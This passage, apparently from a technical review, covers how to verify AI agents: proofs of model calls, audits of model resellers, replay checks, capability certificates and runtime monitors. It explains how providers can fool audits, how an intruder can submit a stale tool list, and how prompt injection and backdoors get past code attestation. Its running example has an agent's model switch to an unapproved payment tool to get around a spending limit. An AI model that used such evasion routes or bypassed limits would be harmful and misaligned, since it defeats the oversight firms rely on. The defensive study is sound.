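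To prove an output, the operator hands over a trace of the model and tool calls behind it, with a proof for each call. The verifier checks the proofs and reruns the simple steps between the calls. For the arbitration agent, the verifier would confirm that the program built the prompt from the evidence in the specified way and took the ruling from the right part of the reply. The local program needs no proof of its own because these steps always give the same result for the same input.

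According to the composition theorem, nobody can forge a whole trace unless they can forge the proof for at least one component. If a verifier accepts a false output after confirming that each step follows from the one before, at least one component's proof must be false. If the chance of forging each of N proofs is at most δ, the chance of forging the trace is at most N·δ.

The theorem applies only to attackers who can defeat none of the methods in use. An agent that uses web proofs for its model and a TEE proxy for prices is vulnerable to anyone who can break the TEE. The verifier must also check who owns the keys in the document. An operator who writes the document could name a notary that they secretly run, and every proof would then pass.

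#### A trading agent and its delays

Grigor and colleagues tested VET on VeriTrade, an agent that trades cryptocurrency. VeriTrade uses a TEE proxy to fetch prices from CoinGecko and forecasts from the prediction market Polymarket. It then gets a trading decision from Claude Haiku 4.5 and makes a web proof of the response. Each decision took 5.8 seconds on average over 20 runs. When the call to the model also went through a TEE proxy, it took 4.2 seconds.

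They also timed conversations with five models. Each message was small, with about 500 bytes going out and 1 KB coming back.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s (1.5×) | 7.30 s (3.4×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s (1.4×) | 6.61 s (3.7×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s (1.2×) | 8.86 s (1.9×) |
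| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s (1.8×) | 5.94 s (7.9×) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s (1.8×) | 6.03 s (6.7×) |

Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically under three times a direct call. That holds for short conversations, but by the 32nd message four of the five models had exceeded it. The overhead depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, and an agent normally resends the whole conversation with every request. They suggest summarising older messages to keep requests short. They already prepare the next connection while the current one is in use, which cut the setup time for a six-message session from 9.8 seconds to about 1.5 seconds.

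A few extra seconds don't matter for an arbitration ruling or a laptop order, but the size limits may be a problem. The public notary in the tests accepted 4 KB of outgoing data per session, which is less than two pages of evidence. The researchers' own notary accepted 64 KB.

### What the host can still do

VET assumes that the outside services behave correctly. A web proof can show that a price came from CoinGecko's server, but not that the price was right. The host can also delay an output or never release it. VET doesn't guarantee that a proof is recent either, so an operator could present last week's trading decision as today's. Grigor and colleagues propose trusted timestamps or public random values to prevent this.

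As with BAID, an arbitration agent's operator can also ask the model again until it gives the desired ruling. If p is the chance of that ruling in one attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.2 probability of success, at least one of ten will succeed 89% of the time. A deadline wouldn't help much, because the operator can make the attempts in parallel. A seed chosen jointly by the two sides would help, but the provider has to support this, and outputs can vary even with the same seed. The notary could count the agent's sessions and report the number to the verifier, as long as the operator can't open sessions under another name.

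### Which model is behind the server?

A web proof identifies the server by its certificate. The server's owner writes the model's name in the reply, so the owner can send the request to a cheaper model and still give the original name. The problem is worse when an agent buys access through a reseller, because the proof shows only that the reply came from the reseller.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 more cheaply, or in countries where the official service isn't available. They found 17 of these services in use in 187 research papers. They tested eight models from each of three services using LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a model chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.8%), the answers matched a different model better than the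 advertised one. Two of the versions sold as GPT-5, for example, most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

This is good evidence that some resellers swap models, but 45.8% is not a reliable estimate of the fraud rate. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a newer or larger model of the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to choose. When Zhang and colleagues tried LLMmap on six test services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed 5% of swaps.

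A matching fingerprint is not conclusive either. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's official service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. LLMmap still identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. Different settings might explain the drop, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Either way, an agent relying on a reseller for such answers would get more wrong ones.

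#### A test for less than five cents

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a much cheaper test. It relies on the fact that models have habits even in meaningless choices. Asked to pick a number at random, one model may favour 7 and another 42. The auditor puts five simple questions of this kind to the reseller, 50 times each, and counts the answers. It compares the counts with 1,000 answers per question from a trusted source, usually the official service. For each question it calculates

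χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

where the expected counts are what both services would give if they shared the same habits. A large χ² means that the difference is unlikely to be chance. A further formula combines the five results so that one very revealing question isn't drowned out by four uninformative ones.

The researchers tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 current models as another. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, so the design firm could afford to run one every day.

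The test detects a change in behaviour, which isn't always a change of model. For some models, a small change in the system prompt or settings made an honest service fail. The auditor also needs a trusted source for comparison. The test therefore works against resellers, but if the official provider of a secret model swaps it for another, customers have nothing to compare it with.

#### How a dishonest provider avoids detection

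*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of audit against providers that try to evade them.

A provider can substitute a quantised copy of a model, which stores the same weights with less precision and so costs less to run. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers on 10,000 examples from each version of a model to tell the original's output from the quantised copy's. Their accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing. An earlier study had reached about 98% with the same method when the models were unrelated. The two versions also had similar scores on standard benchmarks. This is the least harmful swap for the customer, because the copy behaves so much like the original.

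A provider can also substitute a different model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues used a statistical test, called model equality testing, to compare text from a provider with text from the advertised model. For some large models, the test could detect a quantised copy, but when the provider used the copy for only 20% of requests, the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest provider.

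The simplest way for a provider to cheat is to recognise the audit and answer it with the right model. An audit that repeats five fixed questions 50 times each can be recognised because it doesn't look much like an agent's usual work. An auditor can hide test questions among real requests and keep changing them, but the provider has a strong incentive to keep looking for them. Asking the model for its name is useless, because the system prompt can make it give a different one.

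Some services also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word it produced. Cai and colleagues found these the strongest evidence available to an outside auditor, though they too vary a little between machines. The auditor needs its own copy of the model to compare them with, and the provider can stop returning them.

Providers could also run their models in TEEs and let customers check the attestation reports, but customers cannot force them to. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, running in a TEE reduced total output by only 2.9% when the server handled 64 requests at once.

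#### SVIP: evidence from inside the model

As a model reads a prompt, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called hidden states, which depend closely on its weights. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SVIP*, use them to identify the model. They had in mind marketplaces where small companies rent out spare computing power to run open-weight models. The marketplace prepares the check:

1. It trains a small network to work out a label from the hidden states of the right model. The label depends on the prompt and on a secret.
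2. It gives the customer the secret, and the provider only an encoded form of it.
3. For each prompt, the provider condenses the hidden states and the encoded secret into about 4 KB of numbers, and returns them with the reply.
4. The customer's software works out the label from these numbers, calculates the correct label from the prompt and the secret, and checks that the two are close.

Another model's hidden states give the wrong label. The secret is essential because, if there were none, a provider could calculate the correct label and search for numbers that produce it. That attack worked 99.9% of the time on a version with no secret.

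Sun and colleagues tested five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters against six smaller substitutes. The check rejected honest providers in fewer than 5% of prompts, accepted a substitute in fewer than 3%, and took less than 0.01 seconds. If the errors are independent, a customer can bring both error rates below 1 in 100,000 by combining the results from 30 prompts.

However, the marketplace has to issue a new secret every 400 to 600 prompts, because a provider that sees several hundred prompts under one secret can train an adapter that makes a small model's hidden states resemble the large one's. The customer must also trust the marketplace, and the provider has to cooperate. The numbers come from the prompt, not the reply, so in the basic protocol a provider could run the large model over the prompt to get the right hidden states and then write a long reply with a small model.

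### Checking by replay

A verifier can also rerun some of the agent's work and compare the results. Zhou proposes a method for this alongside certificates for an agent's tools. The agent records each input and the model's settings. The verifier later gives the same input to the declared model and measures how closely the new output matches the old one. Whoever sends the input must sign it, because otherwise the agent could invent an input that makes a false output look right.

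Rerunning everything would double the cost, so the verifier checks a sample. Suppose a fraction d of the agent's runs deviate from what the declared model would produce, and the verifier picks n runs at random. If a check always catches a deviation, the chance that all n pass is

(1 − d)^n

The verifier decides how small this chance must be before it rules out a given d. Call that level a, for example 0.05. The largest fraction e that it cannot rule out satisfies (1 − e)^n = a, which gives

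e = 1 − a^(1/n)

With a = 0.05, an agent that passes 10 checks could still be deviating in up to 25.9% of its runs. After 100 checks, the limit is about 3%. Zhou uses the stricter a = 0.01, which raises the limits to 36.9% and 4.5%. When the number of checks n is large, the limit e is roughly ln(1/a)/n, so halving it takes twice as many checks.

A 3% limit is reassuring for laptop orders but not for an agent that handles one $40,000 job among hundreds of small ones. An operator who cheats only on that job has a good chance of passing 100 random checks. The verifier is more likely to catch this if it always checks the largest jobs.

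The formula also requires that the agent cannot predict which runs the verifier will check, and that it behaves the same way afterwards. If the checks are special test prompts that the agent can recognise, passing them says little about its real work. And if a check catches a deviation only with probability c, each one fails with probability c·d, and the limit rises to

e = (1 − a^(1/n)) / c

| Checks passed | Limit if every deviation is caught | Limit if half are caught |
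|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 51.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

(Both columns use a = 0.05.)

#### Why honest models fail replays

Catching every deviation is difficult because even the promised model can give different outputs to the same prompt. Zhou gave 100 prompts to nine models from seven providers, with the randomness setting at zero, and repeated each prompt ten times. (The paper reports 5,400 calls in total, fewer than this design implies.) The main measure was the share of positions at which two outputs had the same character.

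| Model | Average match between its own outputs |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Outputs from different models matched at 0.114 on average. Replay can therefore easily tell Haiku from another model, but Kimi's outputs resemble each other only slightly more than they resemble another model's. Raising the verifier's threshold to reject more substitutes also rejects more honest agents. At the best compromise Zhou found across all nine models, the share of honest repeats rejected and the share of other models' outputs accepted add up to about 43%.

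Part of the problem is that the measure compares replies character by character. One extra word near the beginning of a reply shifts every later character, so the match score drops sharply even though the meaning is the same. But changing a price from $1,380 to $1,480 alters only one character, so the reply would still pass a threshold that tolerates normal variation. Zhou's bound counts only runs whose match falls below the threshold, so its guarantee does not cover small but important changes.

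Regenerated text matches the original much more closely when the sampling settings or hardware are fixed. Zhou cites work in which regenerating text with the same sampling settings reproduced more than 98% of tokens, and a system that produced identical output every time on fixed hardware. Ordinary paid services don't offer these conditions. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers of two open-weight models, always asking for the most likely next token, and never got exactly the text their own copy produced.

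Replay was much better at detecting deliberately altered models. Zhou fine-tuned three small open-weight models to misbehave when their input contained a hidden trigger. Ten checks exposed the altered model in about 99% of trials, even without the trigger, because the extra training had also changed its ordinary answers. Zhou leaves open whether a more careful attacker could avoid changing those answers.

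The reliability of a replay also depends on the verifier's copy of the model. If the verifier sends the recorded input to the same provider, and the provider has quietly switched models for everyone, the old and new outputs will match. The check then catches an operator who altered a reply, but not a provider that switched models.

If nobody can replay one agent in a chain, the evidence for all the agents after it is weaker. Suppose the laptop order passes through three agents, and the middle one uses a model that rarely gives the same output twice for the same input. A replay can show that the last agent handled its instructions correctly, but those instructions came from the middle agent, and nobody can confirm how it produced them. Zhou recommends putting the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain and, where that isn't possible, having a person or a TEE check the result before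 the next agent receives it.

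## Does running the approved code make it the approved agent?

The firm's control program P can run exactly as approved while the agent around it changes. P reads its system prompt from a file, gets tools from outside services, loads notes from memory and spends money under permissions that somebody else grants. A measurement that covers only P stays the same when any of these change.

### A new payment tool

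Suppose P gets its tools from several MCP servers. When P starts, it requests a list of tools from each server. It passes the names and descriptions to the language model and runs whichever tool the model picks. Before running the tool called "pay", P checks the price against the $1,500 limit.

The firm's office manager connects the agent to a bookkeeping service to file receipts. Two weeks later, the service adds a tool called "settle_invoice", which can pay suppliers from the firm's account. P loads the new tool the next time it starts. An employee then asks for a $2,400 laptop. P blocks the call to "pay", so the model tries "settle_invoice" instead. P has no rule about that tool, so P runs it and the payment goes through.

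P's file is still byte-for-byte identical, so SPIRE would compute the same hash, a TEE would report the same measurement, and a zkVM would produce a valid proof under the same program commitment. This evidence would be correct, because P did run as written.

The firm could build a fixed list of tools into P, or put the list in a configuration file that the TEE measures. A new tool would then change the measurement. But many firms connect agents to tool servers so they can add tools without rebuilding anything.

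Other parts can change in the same way. Someone could plant a false note in the agent's memory that the firm has changed suppliers. The payment service could raise the agent's spending cap. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) adds that a shared software library on the machine can change without altering the program that loads it.

### Certifying the tools as well as the key

Zhou calls the laptop problem "silent capability escalation" and proposes putting the agent's tools in its certificate. Under this scheme, a person or organisation must approve any change to what the agent can do, which depends on its model, tools and permissions. These change fairly rarely. The agent's conversations and memory influence what it chooses to do, but they change all the time and don't need approval.

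The certificate contains the agent's public key, the model's name and version, limits on what the agent may delegate, and a capability manifest. For each tool, the manifest gives a name, a version, a hash of the code and a set of permissions. The issuer puts the entries in a standard order and computes

H_cert = SHA-256(approved manifest)

Each time the agent requests access to a service, the same calculation on its current tools gives

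H_now = SHA-256(current manifest)

and the service grants access only if H_now = H_cert. The service also checks that the certificate leads back to a trusted issuer, that the request is within the agent's limits, and that nobody has revoked the certificate. In the laptop example, "settle_invoice" would add an entry to the current manifest. The hashes would differ, and the agent would lose access until somebody at the firm approved the new tool.

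The basic version shows the verifier the whole manifest, which could reveal the firm's suppliers or purchasing methods. A second version uses a signature scheme that lets the agent prove facts about its certificate while hiding the other entries. Checking such a proof takes 13.8 milliseconds, compared with about 0.1 milliseconds for the basic version.

Zhou criticises BAID because its program commitment stays the same when an agent finds new tools, which can matter, as the laptop example shows. However, BAID also fixes a hash of the agent's profile, so a firm could list the permitted tools there and write P to refuse all others. Zhou's speed comparison is less convincing. It lists BAID at about 120 seconds per proof for running an entire language model, but the BAID prototype proves only the agent's own program.

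#### What the tests covered

Zhou built a research assistant from five agents, using real calls to Claude, and tried seven attacks on it. The manifest and certificate checks caught five of them, including an added tool, a tool with altered code, and a switch from Claude Sonnet 4 to the smaller Haiku 4.5. Signed logs and a replay caught the other two. The detection system raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs with 630 tool calls, and it added about 10 milliseconds to a task that took a minute.

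OAuth caught none of the seven attacks, but it was not designed to compare tool lists. Zhou tested nine more attacks only with small automated checks of the algorithms, and states that these checks do not measure resistance to real attackers. None of the seven attacks on the full system involved an agent that lied about its tools.

#### Who computes the current hash?

That omission matters because, in the version that hides entries, the agent computes H_now itself. In the basic version, the verifier hashes a list of tools but still relies on someone to supply an honest list. An intruder who controls the agent can add "settle_invoice" and keep submitting the old list, and the hashes will match. Zhou's threat model includes this intruder because it allows attackers to take over agents.

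A gateway between the agent and its tools is more reliable, because it can block any call to a tool that isn't in the manifest. Zhou built a small one, which stopped an injected tool in under 0.2 milliseconds. But the firm's administrators can change an ordinary gateway, so the shop would need one that runs in a TEE, like cMCP, and handles every payment.

#### Tools with secret code

Zhou hashes the source code of an open-source tool, but only the public description of a closed-source one (its name, version, and request and reply formats). The company that runs the bookkeeping service could therefore change "settle_invoice" to send a copy of every invoice to a third party, and H_now would still equal H_cert as long as the description stayed the same.

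Zhou suggests catching such changes by replay, since a tool that behaves differently should lead to different outputs. Replay would catch a tool that started returning wrong prices, but it would miss one that sent a copy of the data elsewhere and still returned its usual reply, as postmark-mcp did after its malicious update. Replaying a payment could also send the money twice.

Some tools have no useful description to hash. A tool that can run any command on the computer can do almost anything, including downloading and starting another payment program. The manifest correctly lists the tool but doesn't show what the agent will do with it. Zhou proposes confining such tools to a restricted environment or monitoring them as they run.

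### Checking the prompt too

Zhou's certificate has no field for the system prompt. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* checks the prompt, along with the agent's model and tools, just before the model runs.

Its researchers simulated organisations with teams of agents and tried 14 kinds of attack. They ran each attack with five different wordings on five models, and repeated every combination three times. A panel of language models judged whether each attack had been stopped. The check on the agent's setup made a clear difference to three attacks:

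| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| A different model replaces the approved one | 0% | 100% |
| A poisoned tool replaces the search tool | 81% | 100% |
| Somebody adds a hidden instruction to the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The first row shows why a check is necessary. The substitute model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the job, so nothing in the conversation revealed the substitution. In the other two cases, some models refused to follow the harmful instructions even without the check.

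The paper's main result is that the full system raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. That result combines measurements with values the researchers inferred from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks they tested under every setting, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Much of the gain came from identity, certificate and permission checks, which don't involve the program or prompt.

The check itself has several gaps. The simulation identifies the search tool by its module and function names, so an attacker can edit the code inside the function without changing either name. All the organisations run in one process, and the measurements come from the agent's own host. The researchers acknowledge that a compromised host could falsify them.

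The software they released lets a receiving organisation check the caller's setup, which is closer to what the shop needs. But the caller's own certificate authority sets the approved values and the caller's host reports the current ones, so the shop would be comparing two statements from the firm.

The simulation also checks only the first agent that a request reaches. If a laptop order passed through three agents, somebody could edit the second agent's prompt without causing a mismatch. When a request moves to another organisation, the only check on entry is whether that partner has been revoked. The researchers say a real deployment should check the receiving agent at every step.

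Even if every host reports honestly, the methods notice different changes:

| Change | Hash of P alone | Capability certificate | ATI simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payment tool | No | Yes | Not tested |
| New code under a tool's old name | No | Only for open-source tools | Only if the module or function name changes |
| Different model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edited system prompt | No | No | Yes |
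| Planted note in memory | No | No | No |
| Hidden instruction on a web page | No | No | No |

### Approved code that follows the wrong instructions

The problems in the last two rows are hard to fix by measuring more. As Zhou points out, a language model processes tool descriptions, its user's instructions and text from a web page as the same kind of input. Any of them may influence what the agent does next. The firm could hash every page the agent reads, but nobody could have approved those hashes in advance, because the agent reads different pages for each order.

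Otsuka and colleagues describe the problem as a difference between the integrity of code and the integrity of intent. If hidden text causes an agent to steal data, a TEE will still run the agent faithfully. A zero-knowledge proof may correctly show that the agent had permission to open the database. The agent's key, certificate and model hash all remain valid, so the verifier has no sign that it should stop trusting the agent.

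In the ATI experiments, for example, the models resisted prompt injection in 51% of trials without any defences and in 52% with all the blocking checks switched on. None of the checks was designed to stop injection.

A measurement of P is still useful here because P limits "pay" even when the model is misled. A measurement is much less informative for an agent whose program does little more than pass text to a model and carry out the reply.

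### What if the program is secret?

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. Allen and colleagues point out that knowing exactly which language model produced an answer doesn't show that the model is trustworthy. They add that even someone with a model's weights has no generally effective way to find a hidden backdoor. An encrypted connection to the right program doesn't keep data private if the program passes that data on.

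With an open program, the shop can at least read the code or ask an expert to. If the program is secret, the shop has only a reference value from the developer. Imamura notes that a match in that case shows only that "something with this digest is running". The developer could have put a backdoor in the program before computing the hash.

#### Attesting what a program does

According to Imamura, researchers raised this objection more than twenty years ago. In 2004, Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed semantic remote attestation, in which a trusted virtual machine (the software layer that executes the program) reports on the program's properties instead of its hash. The same year, Sadeghi and Stüble argued that people care about a program's properties, not which particular file has them.

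For the laptop order, the property might be "this program never pays more than $1,500". Two versions of P that differ only in a corrected typo would both have this property, but P′ would not. The shop could therefore accept either version of P without updating a list of hashes.

However, someone has to establish that the property is true. Zhou cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's output is safe. A trusted virtual machine can enforce a simple rule as the program runs, or a reviewer can prove that one carefully written program follows it. It is much harder to check that an agent acts in the firm's interest. The shop also gives up knowing exactly which program is running, and one that respects the spending limit may still copy the shop's price list.

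Later schemes used a trusted organisation to certify programs. Imamura objects that such a certificate proves only that the organisation signed it, not that anybody inspected the code. The attestable audit that Imamura proposes runs the inspection in a TEE:

1. A builder program in a TEE compiles the secret source code. It signs a report linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program.
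2. An auditor program in a TEE runs a set of tests on the same source. It signs a report with the source's hash, the test settings and the results.
3. The finished program later presents an ordinary attestation report with its measurement.
4. The verifier checks that this measurement matches the builder's report, and that both reports give the same hash for the source.

The verifier learns the test results without seeing the program. The builder and auditor must be public, or the developer could use an auditor that reports false results. The method can also cover model weights, for example by attesting a score on a test of resistance to prompt injection. Jin and colleagues mention earlier systems that attest a model's accuracy, fairness or safety scores. Their own system, Proof-of-Guardrail, attests a public safety filter around a private agent.

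The value of an audit depends on its tests. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, can show only that those inputs caused no failure. A developer can also run many audits and present the one that passed, so Imamura advises verifiers to specify the tests they require. Imamura's prototype used a scanner called Bandit to look for insecure patterns in a Python script and produced a signed result, but it did not carry out the whole chain of checks.

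*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) suggests having a public language model inspect the secret code for whatever worries the user. This could cover concerns that are hard to turn into a formal test. The paper calls the result a "soft guarantee", since the model may overlook something.

#### Attesting what an agent has done

AEGIS, the system in *Attestation is All You Need*, checks an agent's actions instead of its code. It is designed for shared scientific computers, where an agent with valid credentials might read poisoned data and start stealing files. Each agent gets a signed profile listing the files, network addresses and tools it may use, and how much data it may send. A monitor in the operating system records what the agent does and sends signed evidence to a central verifier, by default every second. If the agent breaks a rule, the system can slow it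 down, cut off its access or end the job.

The researchers tried four attacks three times each, and AEGIS detected every one, typically after half a second. It raised no alarms during six ordinary workflows with 42 actions. The test was small, but it shows that the system can detect a misled agent even when the agent's code is unchanged.

Even a half-second delay in detection may be long enough for an attacker to steal a key. Between 50 and 519 bytes had typically left the machine before AEGIS detected the attack, and an Ed25519 private key is only 32 bytes long. Otsuka and colleagues describe systems that avoid this delay by checking each proposed action against a policy before carrying it out. Both those systems and AEGIS depend on someone writing good rules. In a simulated comparison, AEGIS missed all four attacks when its profile restricted only file locations.

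AEGIS would probably miss the $2,400 laptop payment as well. It monitors files, programs, network addresses and amounts of data, but the payment goes over an encrypted connection to the bookkeeping service, which the agent is allowed to contact to file receipts. A $2,400 payment also takes about as much data as a $1,380 one. A rule in the payment service would work better, because the service can read the amount.

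The shop also can't rely on AEGIS evidence if it suspects the firm, because AEGIS assumes that nobody has tampered with the operating system's kernel, the monitor or the job scheduler, and the machine's operator controls all three.

### How should a verifier handle updates?

Any change to the code changes its hash, so a shop that checks for an exact hash will reject a legitimate update just as it would reject substituted code. If the firm fixes a serious security bug in P on Tuesday and a reviewer approves the new version on Friday, a shop that accepts only approved hashes will reject the repaired agent until Friday and keep accepting the vulnerable one. Bicakci notes that the strength of attestation evidence depends partly on how fresh the verifier's reference values are.

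Someone also has to revoke old approvals. Imamura describes policies that allow a list of hashes, such as those for an acceptable range of versions, and block versions with known flaws. Somebody must keep both lists up to date. A flaw in the TEE can force a developer to repeat an attested build on repaired hardware, even if the source hasn't changed. If the build isn't reproducible, the new file will have a different measurement, and the developer will have to replace the running program.

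Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year. Each operation takes under 0.1 milliseconds, so the computing time is trivial, but a person who spent half an hour reviewing each change would need 260 hours a year.

To reduce this work, Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically and entries that accept a range of versions, such as any release of a search tool from 2.0 up to 3.0. Such an entry saves work only if it doesn't specify the exact code of each release. A rule like this would have accepted the malicious version of postmark-mcp, which was numbered 1.0.16, like a minor update.

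The shop could instead approve a publisher and accept any code signed with the publisher's key. It would then accept security fixes immediately, and it could keep out old releases by requiring a minimum version number. But attestation would show only that the agent is running code the publisher signed. A dishonest publisher, or a thief with the publisher's key, could change the program as easily as the holder of an agent's key can today.

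| What the verifier approves | An honest security fix | A malicious update | Whom the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each exact version | Waits for review | Gets in if the reviewer misses it | The reviewer |
| A range of versions | Gets in at once | Gets in if its number is in the range | Whoever publishes releases under that name |
| A publisher | Gets in at once | Gets in if it has the publisher's signature | The publisher and its key storage |
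| Any version that passes set audits | Gets in after the tests | Gets in if the tests miss it | The test tools and the TEE |

Automatic audits may miss small, deliberate changes. The line that made postmark-mcp malicious added a recipient to an email, which email programs normally do, so a scanner looking for insecure code could easily miss it. A public log of releases would help investigators afterwards. A waiting period would give them time to find the change before customers install it, but it would also delay urgent fixes.

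A verifier can also combine these rules. If a small wrapper enforces the $1,500 limit, the shop could require an exact version of the wrapper and accept any release from the publisher for everything else. This works only if every payment must pass through the wrapper. In the laptop example, "settle_invoice" bypassed the limit.
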